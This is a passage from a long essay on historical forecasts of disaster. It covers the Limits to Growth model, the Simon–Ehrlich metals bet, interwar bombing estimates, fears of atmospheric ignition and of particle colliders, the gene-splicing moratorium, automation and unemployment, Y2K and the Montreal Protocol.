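years. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9 per cent, which gives 20 years. The next column assumed five times as much oil and gave 50 years. The authors were illustrating how little the extra oil would help, and they didn't claim that the known reserves were all there was. Still, reserves are a poor guide to what is in the ground, because companies only look for as much as they expect to need. The world has since pumped about three times the reserves listed in that table.

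### Has the standard run failed?

The economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of model twice. *Measurement Without Data*, his 1973 review of Jay Forrester's predecessor to World3, complained that Forrester had not tested his equations against real figures and had left out prices, substitution and steady technical progress. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken single equations out of the model and compared them with data in which everything was changing at once. That was a reasonable defence of the equations, but the model still left out steady technical progress.

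World3 included technological improvements only as one-off gains, which exponential growth soon used up. Researchers at the University of Sussex reran the models in 1973 and found that the collapse could be put off indefinitely if technology stretched resources and reduced pollution by one or two per cent more every year. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether progress will keep compounding.

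In 1992, after *Beyond the Limits* updated *The Limits to Growth*, Nordhaus estimated that limited land and resources would slow growth in income per person by roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would be a real cost but far from a collapse.

Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared the model with what happened from 1970 to 2000. He found in 2008 that the data matched the standard run better than two more hopeful scenarios in the book. In 2014 he extended the comparison to 2010 and reached the same conclusion. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, using data up to about 2019, found that the closest fits were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

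In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data as closely as possible. The adjusted model still produces overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. Population, industry and pollution all grew from 1970 to 2000, as they did in nearly every scenario, and extending the 1970 trends in a straight line would also have matched much of the data. The collapse in the standard run depends on the total stock of resources left, which nobody can measure directly. Nebel and colleagues also kept the model structure that Nordhaus had criticised, so their result doesn't address his criticism.

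Even so, it is too early to call the standard run refuted, because the scenarios diverge sharply only from about the 2020s and the fall in population isn't due until about 2030. World industrial output per person was still growing in the early 2020s, which is an early sign against it. If that growth continues through the 2030s and no rise in death rates reduces the population, the standard run will have failed. The version with doubled resources will take longer to test. Recht fairly objects that the simulation gave Ehrlich's rough calculations an "illusory objectivity", but that doesn't make the forecast false.

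### A bet on five metals

Simon wanted a quicker test, so he offered to bet that the price of a raw material would not rise after allowing for inflation. Anyone who accepted could choose the material and a date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted in 1980, with John Holdren and the physicist John Harte. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the group the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, and the group would pay him if they cost less.

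The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The basket was now worth about $424 in 1980 money. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

*Better lucky than good*, a later analysis, treats the bet as a short sale, in which someone profits if the price of an asset falls. Simon's possible losses had no limit, whereas Ehrlich and his friends could lose at most $1,000, because a price can't fall below zero.

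Some of the price falls fit Simon's theory well. Telephone companies were replacing copper wire with glass fibre, and drinks companies had been replacing tin with aluminium. But the price of tin also crashed in 1985 because an international cartel ran out of money to prop it up. The bet also began at the end of a decade of high commodity prices, and a severe recession followed.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the Simon–Ehrlich bet for each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of them, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. The decade they actually bet on was one of the fifteen worst for him. The investor Paul Kedrosky also re-ran the bet, and found that Simon won almost every bet that started between 1980 and 1993, while Ehrlich won those that started from 1994 (described in Knowledge Problem's *Simon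 V. Ehrlich, Again*).

Kiel and colleagues rightly conclude that Simon was lucky, but their figures don't show that metals became steadily scarcer. The 99 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades, and the last of them ends at the height of a commodity boom. Average gains can also mislead. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, it ends where it began, but the average of a 100 per cent gain and a 50 per cent loss is a 25 per cent gain. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won the bet in five of the twentieth century's ten decades, and would also have won a single bet on the whole century.

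Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects instead that prices show how scarce one resource is compared with others, but not how much of everything is left. If every resource became scarcer together, their relative prices might not change. That is true, but general scarcity would also have made people poorer, and most people became much richer over the twentieth century.

A single bet can show very little. Suppose that falling metal prices were 70 per cent likely if Simon was right about resources and 40 per cent likely if Ehrlich was. A reader who initially thought each man equally likely to be right should be about 64 per cent confident in Simon after his win. The bet also had nothing to do with famine, so a win for Ehrlich would not have shown that one was coming.

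### What the chain needs

Simon's chain depends on a price that somebody has to pay and that is free to move, which American price controls restricted in the 1970s. The price must also reach the people who could relieve the shortage. It reflects only the demand of people with money, so it did not reflect the needs of the labourers who starved in Bangladesh in 1974.

Innovation also takes time, and prices can rise early enough to allow for it. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling explained how this happens. An owner who expects oil to be scarce in ten years can leave it in the ground and sell it then. If enough owners do this, the price rises now, long before the oil runs short. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an owner who could make $20 a barrel today will wait only if he expects to make at least $33 in ten years. But he has to see the shortage coming and be confident that nobody will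 take his oil before then. When an embargo or crop failure comes without warning, people need stocks, imports or aid to get through it, as India needed American grain in 1966.

Most attempts to relieve a shortage fail, so a society must be able to survive the failures. A company that drills a dry well loses its money, and the next company can learn from the mistake. BASF could learn from its burst ammonia reactors. The search for a solution can continue because each failure is small compared with the whole economy. People who forecast hazards, including those who warn about AI, usually deny that failures would be small enough for this in the case they have in mind.

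Finally, a substitute has to be physically possible and affordable. Glass fibre can replace copper wire because a telephone company only needs something that carries a signal. Plants have no substitute for phosphorus, which every living cell needs, though farmers can waste less of it and recycle more.

Simon was careless about this condition. He wrote that people could in principle make copper from other elements, and that this was only a question of cost. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg turned a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, and estimated that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce.

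Simon also described an indoor farm that grew a ton of food a day on one acre under artificial light, enough for a thousand people, and thought that builders could stack such farms "without practical limit". A ton of lettuce would give each of the thousand about 150 calories a day. Stacked farms would relieve a shortage of land but create a shortage of energy, because growing a full diet under lamps would take roughly ten times as much electricity per person as the world now generates, even if 2 or 3 per cent of the electricity ended up as edible calories.

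### When nobody has to pay

When the scarce thing has no price, a shortage can't prompt innovation by making it more expensive. A power station pays for its coal, but unless a government intervenes, it pays nothing for the damage its smoke does, so its owners have no financial reason to look for a cleaner method, however bad the air gets. Cheap shale oil relieved a shortage of oil, but it also gave people more oil to burn, which adds carbon dioxide to an atmosphere that nobody owns.

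A price can encourage innovation that makes a shortage worse when nobody owns the resource. Cod off Newfoundland could be sold once caught, but nobody owned the fish in the sea, so a captain who left some to breed was leaving them for his competitors. Factory trawlers and sonar improved quickly, which let crews catch more fish from a shrinking stock and hastened its collapse. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and about 30,000 people in Newfoundland lost their work.

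Ehrlich seems to have learned from his defeat. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, many of them in things without a price, such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest. *Care to Wager Again?* examines this offer, which Simon refused. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He would have lost on most of the trends that researchers can measure over the following decade.

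He might have noticed a smaller bet that Meadows described in a column about the metals wager. The climate scientist James Hansen bet a sceptical colleague, Hugh Ellsaesser, $100 that the early 1990s would bring a new temperature record. Hansen won within six months, and Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out". One warm year was indeed weak evidence, about as weak as one decade of metal prices.

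Air and water in rich countries had been getting cleaner for forty years, as Simon could point out, but largely because governments passed laws against pollution, often after disasters or public campaigns. Such laws can restore the incentive to innovate by making polluters pay, or by forbidding the old method so that someone can profit from a new one, as happened with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The European Union's carbon market began charging power stations and factories for their emissions in 2005. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated in 2016 that it had increased low-carbon patenting by the regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent.

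## Which predicted disasters from new machines did not happen?

Inventions ended many of the forecast shortages. In a hazard forecast, the invention is the danger, so the absence of a disaster needs another explanation. Experts have feared that bombers would wreck London within weeks, that a nuclear explosion would set the air on fire, that engineered bacteria would cause epidemics, and that machines would leave most people without work. They were wrong for different reasons, and only partly wrong about bombing.

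### Fifty casualties a ton

In 1917 and 1918 German aeroplanes made sixteen night raids on London, killing 270 people and injuring 818. Britain's Air Staff believed that the planes had dropped 21 tons of bombs, or caused 52 casualties per ton. It rounded this to 50, assumed that a third of the casualties would die, and from 1924 used the figure to estimate casualties in future wars.

Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, records how the expected weight of bombs grew:

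| Year of estimate | Bombs expected |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | up to 150 tons a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, and perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

Officials estimated air-raid casualties by multiplying each new forecast of bomb tonnage by fifty. In 1937 a committee planning compensation assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties a ton, that means 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. *The expected holocaust*, a post on the history blog Airminded, lists the harsher assumptions officials were using by about 1938, including 24 deaths a ton. These assumptions would have meant more than a million deaths in sixty days.

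Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, reports that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments didn't know where the multiplier had come from. It was based on a very small and unusual sample. Two raids had caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties, and 123 of them came from one disaster at a printing works. British anti-aircraft shells had caused another 130. Across the whole country, German bombing in the First World War had caused only 16 casualties a ton.

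In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, and the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after it began using that figure, it received data covering nearly the whole war, in which the 730 tons dropped on the city caused an average of 17 casualties per ton. Titmuss couldn't tell from the files whether the other departments ever saw these data.

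The bombs that fell on London and other large British cities in 1940 and 1941 caused between 15 and 20 casualties a ton, according to the later chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*. Either of the larger samples would have given nearly the right rate. About 60,000 British civilians died in the whole war, a tenth of the number expected in the first two months. German aircraft dropped less on London in more than five years than the Air Ministry had expected in the first fortnight.

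Shelters and evacuation averted some of the predicted deaths. Titmuss thinks these precautions and Germany's failure to attack at once explain some of the gap between predicted and actual deaths, but he also blames poor research and an exaggerated idea of German strength.

Officials had also expected panic. Psychiatrists warned in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, and the head of London's police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control fleeing crowds. The panic never happened, but the bombing left huge numbers of people homeless, which took the authorities by surprise. It drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed. The Ministry of Health had sent out a million burial forms before the war, but the government had made far too little provision for people who lost their homes.

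The forecast looks much better outside Britain. On the night of 27 July 1943, British aircraft dropped about 2,300 tons of bombs on Hamburg, starting a firestorm that killed well over 30,000 people. That is about 15 deaths a ton, close to the 17 the Air Staff had assumed for London. In March 1945, American aircraft dropped less than 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo in one night and killed about 100,000 people, or roughly 60 a ton. The single atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima that August had killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year.

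Air forces did become able to destroy cities as people had feared, but a few years later than expected and mainly with fire. Winston Churchill told Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous kind, yet in 1938 civil defence planners assumed that incendiaries would make up only a quarter of the bomb load. Palladium credits the interwar pessimists with foreseeing terror bombing but says they greatly overestimated its strategic effects. That seems right for conventional bombing, since Germany fought on for nearly two years after the Hamburg firestorm and Japan for five months after the Tokyo raid.

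### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated enough gas to cause another, the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, a colleague, dismissed the idea almost at once. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, took it more seriously.

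Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere by comparing how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Fusing nuclei release energy, which heats the air. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which radiate it, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

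Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed the most dangerous plausible value. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest at more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb they were planning could have heated enough air to that temperature. When they wrote up the argument in 1946, after the first explosions, they still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

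The fear was a false alarm, though the physicists could know this only by doing the calculation.

Another American bomb calculation was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the excess to the lithium fuel. About 40 per cent of it was lithium-6, which the scientists expected to react. They had neglected the contribution of the rest, lithium-7, but fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for fusion.

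Fallout reached several inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The Los Alamos physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger to the atmosphere to see whether a disaster was possible at all, whereas Bravo's designers made a best estimate and left out a reaction. Bravo was two and a half times as powerful as planned. The physicists' pessimistic assumptions mattered because an error that large in a best estimate would have wiped out the smallest safety margin in their calculation.

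### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to show that able scientists can get a model wrong even when they know the stakes are high. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

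P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". The first term covers the case in which the argument is right and the second the case in which it contains a serious mistake.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, there is one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. Then

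P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001)

which is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction hardly matters if the report's own figure is high. If the report had said 10 per cent, the answer would still be about 10 per cent.

One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of the chance that a paper has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

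They applied the formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics of two colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Critics also feared "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

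The usual reply is that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been causing equally violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. This reply is incomplete because whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon will probably be moving fast and might fly straight out, whereas two beams colliding head-on could leave something slow enough to stay. Physicists assessing the New York collider in 1999 tried to address this difference with an argument about strange matter in deep space and the rate at which stars explode. They concluded that the risk was below one in 500 million a year.

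That argument had around thirty steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far more than the risk the physicists were estimating. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out an error in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that the danger is small. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

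Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a sturdier case for the Geneva collider in 2008 by using several arguments in turn:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Those created by cosmic rays would then get stuck in the Earth or the Sun, which are still here.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would also have created them in very dense stars, which would have trapped them. Any black hole able to eat the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long ago, and astronomers can see old ones.

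A mistake in one argument matters less when a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, but argues that the chance of a mistake in reaching such a number is vastly larger than the number itself.

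Ord and colleagues still wanted more work before the Geneva collider started. They calculated that, with 6.5 billion people on Earth, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require a risk of disaster below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to meet that limit. They thought assuming this without a further argument would be overly bold.

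They were probably too cautious here. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, and most flawed safety arguments are about things that are in fact safe. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the argument about the New York collider, for example, did not change its conclusion. Collisions could destroy the Earth only if they produced black holes that were stable and grew quickly. The Geneva collider has been smashing particles together since 2009, and its detectors have found no sign of black holes.

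### The biologists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way of moving genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

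In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would add DNA from animal viruses. The group had no evidence that either was dangerous, only a plausible way it might be. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

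About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological precautions meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning genes from the most dangerous germs, remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into formal rules in 1976.

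Evidence soon followed. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could no longer live in the human gut and that researchers could hardly make it cause an epidemic even if they tried. In the same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long stretches that a cell must cut out before it can use the gene. Bacteria can't do this, so most animal genes would do nothing inside them. Government scientists also tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

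The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on genetic engineering in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary care. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The original fear about splicing foreign genes into weakened laboratory bacteria was almost certainly a false alarm. Precautions can make a false alarm look like an averted disaster, but in this case regulators removed most of them, laboratories then did far more of the work, and no epidemic followed. The moratorium was still reasonable in 1974, when nobody had this evidence, and it delayed most work by less than a year. The rules that followed delayed some research for longer, and James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, later said he regretted signing it.

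The verdict doesn't cover changes to germs that are already dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for pest control. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice.

### Machines and the demand for labour

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and smashed machines. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) argue in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that historians have exaggerated how much these workers feared unemployment. In Nottingham, where the riots began, they were angrier about low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, the machines were mostly a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, were clearly trying to hold back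 mechanisation.

David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* admitting that it could harm workers. His example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. His workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which covers the next year's wages and leaves him £2,000 to live on.

One year an employer has half his workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. After spending his usual £2,000 on himself, he has £5,500 left to hire workers, less than half of what he had before. If the machine goes on earning him £2,000 a year, he is no worse off, but many of his workers have lost their jobs.

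The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the capitalist pays for the machine all at once and out of the money for wages. Ricardo thought employers usually introduced machines gradually and paid for them from savings. He also expected higher output to lead to more saving and eventually more demand for labour.

The fear returned in a much stronger form in March 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group expected "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, to let factories produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer people. They thought most people would then be unable to earn a living, so they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

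American unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and the number of Americans in work has more than doubled since the memorandum. A national commission told Johnson in 1966 that weak demand explained the high unemployment of the preceding years better than automation did. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War raised demand. Productivity growth slowed from the early 1970s, whereas the group had expected it to speed up.

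Similar predictions have continued. Mokyr and colleagues note that in 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who thought the world might need as little as 2 per cent of its labour force within thirty years. In 2025, more than half of the world's adults were in work.

Mokyr and colleagues give two main reasons why total employment held up during the Industrial Revolution. First, machines could do only a few of the things people do, and they created demand for people to do the rest, such as mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Second, inventors came up with new products as well as cheaper ways of making old ones. These products created jobs that economists in 1821 could not have forecast, so a weaver's child could become a telegraph operator.

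People also took part of the gain as free time. In the rich Western economies, the average worker worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. The predicted loss of work therefore happened only in a mild form, in which each person worked less but no fewer people worked. Extrapolation overstated even this decline. If the working week in American factories had kept falling as fast as it did between 1900 and 1930, it would have been about 25 hours by 2015.

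The first of these reasons depends on what machines can't do. Early machines replaced strength and dexterity, but they couldn't read, compare or reason. Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that artificial intelligence would make this time different, though they added that people had often said this before.

The losses were also severe for workers whose trades were mechanised. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton industry in the 1820s and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s. Their average earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week in 1806 to little more than 6 in the 1830s, while prices fell by much less. Many weavers stayed at their looms as their pay fell, and the trade largely disappeared within a generation because their children went into other work.

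Workers who kept their jobs waited a long time to benefit. The economic historian Charles Feinstein, whose estimates Mokyr and colleagues cite, found almost no increase in British real wages before 1815 and a rise of less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. That is under 0.4 per cent a year, and it came with longer hours and more dangerous workplaces. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect what the machines had added to output.

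## Which disasters were averted because people acted?

Biologists relaxed their safety rules for gene splicing, watched for illness, and learned that the work was safer than they had feared. Relaxing precautions is usually too risky to try, and without that test, an averted disaster can look just like a false alarm.

Researchers have less risky ways to tell them apart. They can compare places that took a precaution with similar places that didn't. If they have a model that reproduces what did happen, they can calculate what would have happened without the precaution. Or they can look for small failures that the precaution missed. All of these methods can mislead. Careful places may have protected careless ones, for example, and a small failure doesn't prove that a large one was coming.

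### Two missing digits

In the 1960s computer storage was so expensive that programmers left out the century and wrote 1965 as 65. They expected others to replace their programs long before 2000, but many companies and governments were still running them in the 1990s. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, had written some of these programs and told Congress in 1998 that he was "one of the culprits".

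The fault became known as the Year 2000 bug, or Y2K. A program with two-digit years would calculate the age of a child born in 1995 as 99 − 95, or 4, in 1999, but as 0 − 95, or minus 95, in 2000. Some programs stopped at an impossible figure, and others carried on with a wrong one. The payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated children born in 1995 as 95-year-olds and withheld a family allowance from their parents. Sorting went wrong too, because 00 comes before 99, so the newest record looks like the oldest. An automated radio station in New Zealand therefore kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve.

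Thomas (2017) had led the Y2K business of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the work well but also had a stake in its reputation. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* describes two main repairs. The thorough one was to write every year with four digits in every program and file that exchanged dates. The cheaper one, called windowing, only postponed the problem. It kept two digits but had the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019 and all other values as the 1900s.

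The US Department of Commerce estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K bug. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but they are shaky. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the higher figure to a *Newsweek* journalist. Some of the money paid for new computers that companies would soon have bought anyway.

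### Clocks set forward

Engineers could find out some of what would fail in 2000 without repairs by setting a computer's clock forward. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler turned the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could enter or leave. The machines that recorded workers' hours also failed, so the company could not have paid them. The next year a Swedish nuclear utility did the same test, and its computers couldn't recognise the date and shut down the reactor.

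Repairers missed other faults. Nine British hospitals used a system that had worked well for a decade but got the ages of pregnant women wrong from January 2000. The risk of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, and the hospitals wrongly told more than 150 women that they needed no further tests. The mistake was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. A faulty repair also left the Pentagon without satellite intelligence for two and a half hours on the night of the date change.

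The bug was real and could do serious harm through ordinary software. But none of this shows that power grids and banks would have collapsed together, the fear that led people to store water and tinned food. That fear depended largely on embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. After tests in the last months of 1999, the projection fell to 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower.

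### Italy's quiet New Year

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had already said so in print in 1999. His best evidence is Italy, where the official Y2K committee didn't meet until February 1999 and its head guessed that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, but little went wrong in either country. Small firms and schools in the English-speaking world, many of which had also done little to prepare, reopened in January with hardly any trouble. Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired the few systems that had to run without a break and fixed the rest only if they failed.

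Defenders of the spending reply that Italy had fewer computers to repair and did more than it seemed. Thomas reproduces an index that divides each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a proxy for its number of computers. The result is $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The index is crude, but if Italians spent half as much per line as Americans, they can't have done almost nothing. Quiggin calls the appeal to fewer computers "absurd" for a rich country like Italy. He adds that if the usual account of the bug was right, countries with the oldest machines should have suffered most.

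Starting late also had advantages. Repairs cost one or two dollars per line of code in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Software companies also corrected products they sold worldwide. Quiggin objects that shared tools could hardly have helped if engineers really had to check every device individually, and asks why Australia shouldn't have waited too. The first objection is a good argument against the scare about embedded chips. The second is weaker, because somebody had to start early and pay for the tools.

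Part of the apparent calm came from countries not reporting their Y2K failures, although they could not have hidden one as large as a national blackout. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported plenty. In Italy, court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and the system at the central court in Bari erased its data for 1999. Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that many people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

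Fixing the Y2K bug in large payroll, accounting and card-payment systems averted a lot of expensive disruption, but the fear of a general collapse was mostly a false alarm. Nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary, because hardly anyone tried to compare similar organisations that had spent different amounts. Australia's official report on an estimated A$12 billion of spending was only 17 pages long. Quiggin attributes this lack of scrutiny to incentives, because a manager who proposed waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while one who overspent could say that the money had prevented failures.

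In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier compares Y2K spending to fire insurance and thinks the firms that didn't spend the money were lucky. That's a sound reason to spend something on precautions, but it doesn't show that the amount spent was reasonable for the risk.

### How spray cans destroyed ozone

The case that action averted an ozone disaster has to depend on chemistry, measurements and models. Researchers can't compare countries that protected the ozone layer with countries that didn't, because the gases that damage it spread through the whole atmosphere.

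Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where they went. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin scattering of ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. That light is strong enough up there to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule, and then two reactions follow:

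Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but concern then faded. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. Someone judging the warning that year might reasonably have called it exaggerated.

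In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the modellers had left out the clouds that form in the stratosphere during the polar winter. On the surfaces of these clouds, chlorine compounds that do little harm to ozone turn into forms that sunlight easily breaks apart. When the Sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine all at once, and the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at that height within weeks.

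Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They agreed before seeing the best evidence, which an American research plane was collecting in those same weeks. The plane flew from Chile into the ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide (ClO) rising steeply just where ozone fell. Governments later tightened the treaty into a full phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and every country ratified it. Chemical companies found substitutes faster than many of them had said they could.

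### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. Their model let chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern summer at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

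The simulation extrapolates a growth rate over decades, much as Jevons did for coal. It's also hard to believe that people would have let two-thirds of the ozone vanish without acting, so the simulation shows how great the danger was but overstates what this particular treaty achieved. In a 2015 study that needed much less extrapolation, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues used the actual weather and changed only the chemicals. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013, and a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

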